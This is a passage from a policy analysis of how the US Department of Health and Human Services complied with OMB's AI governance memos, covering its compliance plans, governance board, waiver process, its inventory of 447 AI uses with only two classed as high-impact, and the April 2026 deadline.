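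Clark Minor, HHS's acting CAIO and Chief Information Officer, issued the plan. In 2024, too, the department had approached a compliance deadline with an acting CAIO who held another senior job. Under the plan, the acting CAIO would consult the officials responsible for each high-impact use and then "certify waivers", pause the use until staff had reduced the risks, or halt it entirely. HHS presumably meant these options for uses that did not meet the minimum practices, since a compliant use needs none of them. Any Division that could not apply the practices by 3 April 2026 would have to stop using the AI until it complied.

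Many of the promises from the first plan reappear with a later date or none:

| Subject | First plan (2024) | Second plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver procedure | During fiscal 2025 | "Beginning in FY25, and throughout FY26" |
| Written procedure for the minimum practices | During fiscal 2025 | No mention |
| How to recognize uses in the stricter category | Criteria in development | "Clear metrics", which HHS expects to develop |
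| Taxonomy for the inventory | Planned | Still planned |
| Vendors' missing evidence | Voluntary requests | Voluntary requests |
| Generative AI | No mention | A policy in development |

The waiver procedure is the clearest delay. HHS had promised to deliver it during fiscal 2025, but the second plan, dated the last day of that year, extended the schedule to 30 September 2026. That was almost six months after the deadline for which Divisions might need waivers. The first plan's schedule had also extended past the relevant deadline. HHS could fairly blame some of the delay on OMB, which replaced the rules halfway through the year, but the waiver rules hardly changed. Other agencies were further ahead. FedScoop found that all but three of the 20 plans it reviewed covered waivers, and it identified only the Securities and Exchange Commission as still planning to develop a process. None of the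 agencies said that it had approved a waiver.

Under M-25-21, the CAIO must establish a process for determining and documenting which AI uses are high-impact. HHS was again vague about this process. Under the heading "Determinations of Presumed High-Impact AI", it wrote that it was working with Divisions to identify such uses, but it did not explain how staff would document that a presumed use falls outside the category, or name the officials who could make a determination. It also encouraged Divisions to pilot AI but did not describe how the CAIO would certify the pilots.

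The plan gives the ATO two conflicting roles. HHS wanted to speed up the ATO for AI products so that staff could use them sooner, but it also named the ATO as an example of the minimum risk management practices. The ATO is not one of the seven minimum practices, and OMB had noted in M-25-21 that accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from authorizing an information system. As in 2024, a Division could hold an ATO without applying most of the minimum practices.

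HHS said it would define metrics for assessing its AI uses and share the evaluations publicly, but it set no date for publishing them. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish an inventory and summaries of determinations and waivers, but not their evaluations of individual uses.

### The governance board

Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill led the board in the second plan. HHS said the board would meet at least twice a year and oversee all major AI decisions, a broader role than in the first plan. The meeting schedule was a little stricter than required, because OMB's new memo no longer set a minimum of two meetings a year.

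The board's membership meets OMB's rules less clearly. OMB requires a chair at Deputy Secretary level, the CAIO as vice-chair, and appropriate representation from the offices responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. HHS described the members only as "Division leadership from across the Department". It wrote that the board would "work closely with" other senior leaders, including those responsible for IT, data, security, privacy, civil rights and purchasing, which suggests that these leaders advise the board from outside. HHS did not mention budget, statistics or legal counsel, and did not call the CAIO vice-chair.

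The plan may simply describe the board loosely. A Division head can bring a lawyer, and HHS may have a fuller membership list that it has not published. But HHS had to show in the plan that it met the memo, and the board as described there lacks several of the required members. Their absence matters because lawyers and civil rights officials are more likely to object to a use of AI than Division heads, whose programmes would use it.

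### The AI Strategy and the date of the plan

M-25-21 also required a public AI strategy within 180 days, by 30 September 2025. HHS (2025) released its strategy on 4 December, about nine weeks late. A 43-day government shutdown that autumn may explain much of the delay.

HHS dated its compliance plan 30 September but most likely made it public in December. The plan twice refers to the AI Strategy, which came out in December, as already available, once as "recently released" and once as "recently published". HTN's *AI strategy and compliance plan from US Department of Health and Human* (2025), a news report of 9 December, describes the two documents as published together. Carahsoft's *HHS AI Strategic Plan* (2025), from a company that sells technology to the government, also calls the plan a companion to the strategy. HHS's press release of 4 December does not mention the plan. HHS may instead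 have posted the plan in September, wrongly expecting the strategy to come out first. If HHS did post it in December, the public had only four months to read it before the April deadline.

HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* makes governance the first of its five pillars. HHS wanted to standardize the minimum practices across Divisions, keep an inventory that identifies high-impact uses, and publish plain-language summaries "as appropriate". It listed independent review as a practice alongside testing and impact assessments, giving review slightly more prominence than OMB's memo does. HHS also said it had modelled its internal guidance on the AI Risk Management Framework, which its first compliance plan had not mentioned.

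HHS proposed several measures of progress:

- the percentage of high-impact uses with completed assessments and independent reviews;
- the number of public summaries of determinations and waivers;
- the average time to respond to or repair a problem;
- the number of corrective actions completed, and stakeholder satisfaction.

HHS gave these measures only as examples and set no targets or dates. The percentage of reviewed uses would be the most informative, but it depends on how many uses HHS classes as high-impact, so a Division could improve its percentage by classing fewer. A rise in the number of public summaries could mean either that HHS was being more open or that it was exempting more AI from the safeguards.

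## What HHS classed as high-impact, and the April 2026 deadline

In January 2026 HHS published its first inventory under M-25-21. It had 447 entries, the most any agency reported and 65% more than HHS had the year before. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* pointed out that HHS classed only two of them as high-impact. HHS listed another thirteen as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, which exempts them from the minimum practices.

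### Two uses out of 447

Both high-impact entries involve checking identities:

- *Unaccompanied Child Sponsor Identity Verification*, at ACF. ACF's Office of Refugee Resettlement (ORR) cares for children who arrive in the country without a parent, or whom officials have separated from one, and places them with adult sponsors. ACF plans to use computer vision to confirm that a would-be sponsor is the same person at every stage of vetting.
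- iVeri-Fi, at CMS. This tool belongs to a system that supports eligibility workers. CMS wrote that it will "make the adjudication decision" under rules for proving identity remotely, but did not explain which decision it meant.

HHS listed both as pre-deployment, the stage for AI that an agency is still developing or buying. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the iVeri-Fi entry, which reports that a contractor, Secro, began using the tool in 2024. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer questions about testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses. HealthLeaders complained that HHS's data lacked answers about monitoring, appeals and feedback, but HHS did not have to provide them because it listed neither use as deployed.

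The table compares HHS's inventory with other large inventories. The counts come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data.

| Agency | Uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
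| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for most of the high-impact uses. Without them, the government-wide share falls to 2.3%, still about five times HHS's. The true figure may be higher because some agencies, including Commerce, left the category out of their inventories.

An agency that labels a high share of its AI uses high-impact has not necessarily classified them correctly. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* lists a call-centre voicebot and a tool that detects unusual behaviour on computer networks among the high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs. Veterans Affairs may apply the label loosely, but HHS could be much stricter and still find more than two high-impact uses.

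HHS made thirteen of the 110 determinations across all agencies, or 12%, which matches its share of all reported uses. But it exempted an unusually high proportion of the uses it placed in either group, thirteen of fifteen, compared with 97 of 540 (18%) for all other agencies combined. HHS treated its remaining 432 entries as outside the presumption.

The public can examine HHS's decisions more easily than in 2024, because the determinations show which presumed high-impact uses HHS exempted and give a short reason for each.

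### The four tools that lost their labels

None of the four uses that HHS labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 is classed as high-impact in the 2025 inventory. Tracing them takes some guesswork, because HHS published the new inventory without the identification numbers that link entries across years. OMB allows agencies to remove these numbers from the public version, though many agencies kept them.

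| 2024 entry | 2024 label | Match in 2025 | 2025 classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information* (ACF) | Safety-impacting | Same title and purpose, so almost certain | Presumed high-impact but determined not to be |
| *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions* (ACF) | Safety-impacting | *Structuring Notice of Concern Data*, which is probable | Presumed high-impact but determined not to be |
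| *Scholarship Insight* (HRSA) | Rights-impacting | Same title and purpose, so almost certain | Not high-impact, and not presumed to be |
| *Site Application Analysis* (HRSA) | Rights-impacting | Same title and purpose, so almost certain | Not high-impact, and not presumed to be |

ACF's case data tool handles information about family separations. Under a legal settlement, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) must tell ORR about a separated child's parents and the reason for the separation. The information arrives as free text, sometimes with required items missing. The tool extracts the required items and flags any that are missing. In the 2024 entry, HHS wrote that ORR's intake staff do the final review and ask CBP for whatever seems to be missing.

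HHS justified its 2025 determination by saying that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its output is not a principal basis for a decision. The tool appears to do the same job as in 2024, and both memos use the principal basis test, so HHS seems to have changed its mind. The new view is defensible if staff still check the results. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the margin of error for such a tool is "extremely low", because it concerns children separated from their parents. A wrong detail in a child's file could do harm, but a serious subject does not by itself meet the principal basis test.

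The HRSA tools are harder to explain. *Scholarship Insight* is meant to help grade essays by applicants to two federal scholarship programmes for health workers. In the 2024 entry, HHS proposed to train a model on past essays and scores so that it could "do the first cut at scoring", but elsewhere in the entry it described a tool that only points out themes, strengths and weaknesses to human graders. If graders rarely changed the first score, that score could easily become a principal basis for awarding a scholarship. *Site Application Analysis* would help staff decide which clinics may employ members of these programmes, and HHS planned to include a recommendation system.

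Both HRSA tools are still in pre-deployment, so HHS may not have settled how they will work. But the two entries HHS classed as high-impact are also in pre-deployment, which shows that it can classify a tool at that stage.

HHS may have used both possible readings of the high-impact presumption in M-25-21. For the ACF tools, it accepted the presumption and then recorded that the output was not a principal basis for decisions, which fits the reading that every listed use is presumed high-impact. For the HRSA tools, it recorded no presumption. It may have decided that those uses are not on the list, or that the presumption never arose because graders and analysts make the decisions.

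### The "notice of concern" tool

A notice of concern is a report about the safety of a child whom ORR has released. HHS wrote in the 2025 inventory that ORR received hundreds of these notices each day, and that the team reviewing them was understaffed and had a backlog.

The tool in the 2024 entry would turn the text of each notice into structured data, check how staff had categorized it, and recommend which notices the team should read first. HHS stressed that the AI would give recommendations "but not make decisions". Developers used invented notices to write prompts for commercially available language models, and users then tested the system on real notices.

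In the 2025 entry, HHS mentions extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but not setting priorities. It gives almost the same reason for the determination as for the case data tool.

Suppose a long notice is mostly about missed school but includes one sentence about a sponsor hitting the child. If the 2024 tool did not detect that sentence and ranked the notice low, a team with a backlog might not read it for days. Staff would still decide what to do, but the ranking could largely determine when, and the delay could endanger the child. This fits M-24-10's definition of safety-impacting AI, and it would probably also make the tool high-impact under M-25-21, even though staff make the final decision.

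The 2025 tool is harder to classify. The answer depends mostly on how staff use the extracted data, which HHS's published reason omits. If staff read every notice in full and in order of arrival, the data only save them typing, and HHS's reason holds under either memo's definition. But if staff use the data to choose what to read first, the tool delays a notice when it misses a sentence about violence, just as a bad ranking would.

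ACF may have dropped the ranking function, in which case the lower classification reflects a safer tool. It may instead have kept the function and left it out of the description, or the two entries may be for different tools. OMB requires agencies to list a discontinued use as retired in the next inventory, and FedScoop could not find a clear continuation of the 2024 entry. Unless HHS overlooked the rule, the project seems more likely to have been renamed than cancelled.

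### HHS's reasons and the critics' doubts

HHS has not defended its classifications beyond the short reasons in the inventory, and it did not answer FedScoop's detailed questions. The best argument in its favour is that most of its AI is for office work or research. The entries in FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* give this some support: NIH was developing a tool to answer employees' questions about ethics policies, HRSA was developing an agent for public records requests, and CDC was testing OpenAI's Deep Research on large volumes of research and data. NASA openly made the research argument for its own AI, telling FedScoop that most of its systems were in research and had not reached operations (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

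OMB's reporting rules weaken both parts of this argument. As in 2024, agencies could leave most research out of the inventory. For 2025, OMB also let them list twenty common uses separately, including drafting documents, transcribing meetings and sorting email. HHS published such a list, so the 447 entries should already exclude much of its most routine AI.

NIH's share of the inventory is too small to explain why HHS listed so few high-impact uses. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* reports figures from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, on the stages of AI projects at four Divisions. The article presents them as percentages, but NIH's add up to 124, so they are almost certainly counts, which would give NIH 124 of the 447 entries. Even if all 124 were harmless research, HHS would have only two high-impact uses among the other 323.

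Some office tools can also have serious effects. ACF has deployed two tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Neither is one of the two high-impact entries. Leaving them out may be correct if staff investigate each flagged grant themselves. But if staff cancel grants mainly because a tool flagged them, the tool's output is a principal basis for a decision with a material effect on the organizations that lose money.

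Anex-Ries thought the result was worth questioning simply because the inventory had grown without a matching increase in high-impact uses. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the words "principal basis" as a workaround, and that its justifications were only two sentences long. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, was surprised to see so few high-impact uses at HHS, because OMB's definition covers human health and safety. Wirtschafter also called the principal basis test "extremely narrow".

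OMB shares responsibility for these problems. It set no standard for the length or detail of the public summaries of determinations, so two sentences may be enough. It also kept the principal basis test despite the objections raised in 2024. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is the principal basis for a decision when people and software work together. Friedler suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which would be easier to answer but would classify many more uses as high-impact.

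Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union was more concerned that outsiders cannot check the agencies' analysis. Many fields in the inventories are blank. Only one of HHS's entries gives the location of a privacy impact assessment, which the law requires for systems that collect personal information. For the others, HHS gave no link or wrote that the assessment was forthcoming or not public. Wirtschafter nevertheless considered HHS's inventory one of the more detailed for 2025.

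The critics have good reason to be suspicious, but they have not shown that any particular entry is wrong. To do that, they would need to know how much weight staff give to the AI's output, how often staff overrule it and whether staff see the original material. OMB does not ask agencies for this information in the inventory. An inspector or auditor could get it by watching staff work and comparing their decisions with the AI's output.

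### The April 2026 deadline

HHS had promised that by 3 April 2026 its Divisions would apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. HHS did not reply and had not posted an updated inventory. Neither had the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation and Commerce.

Other agencies gave more information. Veterans Affairs filled in the nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, so the deadline no longer applied to them. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from some of their tools. Energy also reported one of the few known waivers, which excused a document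 search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review.

HHS may have had nothing to update, because if both of its high-impact uses really were in pre-deployment, it had no high-impact AI to stop using in April 2026. Similarly, it had no labelled AI in operation when the December 2024 deadline passed. ACF would have to complete the required testing and impact assessment before using its identity check on real sponsors, unless it ran the check as a certified pilot.

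iVeri-Fi is the exception. If Secro was already using it for real eligibility work, CMS had to document the minimum practices by 3 April, obtain a waiver, have it certified as a pilot or stop using it. HHS has not explained which of these it did, if any. OMB's combined inventory, last updated on 14 April according to Government Executive, still had two high-impact uses for HHS, so HHS had apparently not reclassified either of them by then.

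OMB also gave agencies until 3 April to publish a summary of each active waiver. In June 2026, neither HHS's main AI page nor its inventory page had one. HHS had last reviewed both pages before the deadline, and it would have had nothing to post if it had granted no waivers.

HHS set itself a deadline of 30 September 2026 for writing its waiver procedure. It is unclear whether HHS finished it. HHS had promised only to share the procedure within the department, so the public might not know even if it was finished.

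### Changes of leadership and the next plan

Not all the officials named in the second plan stayed in their posts. In the March 2026 reorganization, HHS placed the CAIO under the Chief Information Officer (CIO), with responsibility for "responsible, trustworthy artificial intelligence". By late July, Clark Minor, who had been both CIO and acting CAIO, had left the CIO post and become an adviser, and David Hong had replaced him as acting CIO (Jamison, 2026, *David Hong Named Acting CIO at HHS After Clark Minor Exit*). Hong had earlier been acting chief data and AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office.

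Hong's appointment did not settle who would be CAIO. This matters because only the CAIO can grant waivers or certify pilots. Earlier in the year, acting officials had held six of the eight senior posts in the CIO's office.

The governance board may also get a new chair. The Deputy Secretary chairs it, and in June President Trump nominated Chris Klomp, the director of Medicare and a deputy administrator of CMS, for that post (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Nominates Chris Klomp as HHS Deputy Secretary*). Measles and vaccines dominated the September Senate hearing on Klomp and two other health nominees (Gleeson, 2026, *Measles outbreak, vaccine policy dominate Trump health nominees' Senate hearing*). If confirmed, Klomp would go from helping to run CMS, where iVeri-Fi is, to overseeing AI decisions across HHS.

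HHS must publish its next compliance plan by 30 September 2027, or sooner if OMB updates the memo well before then.
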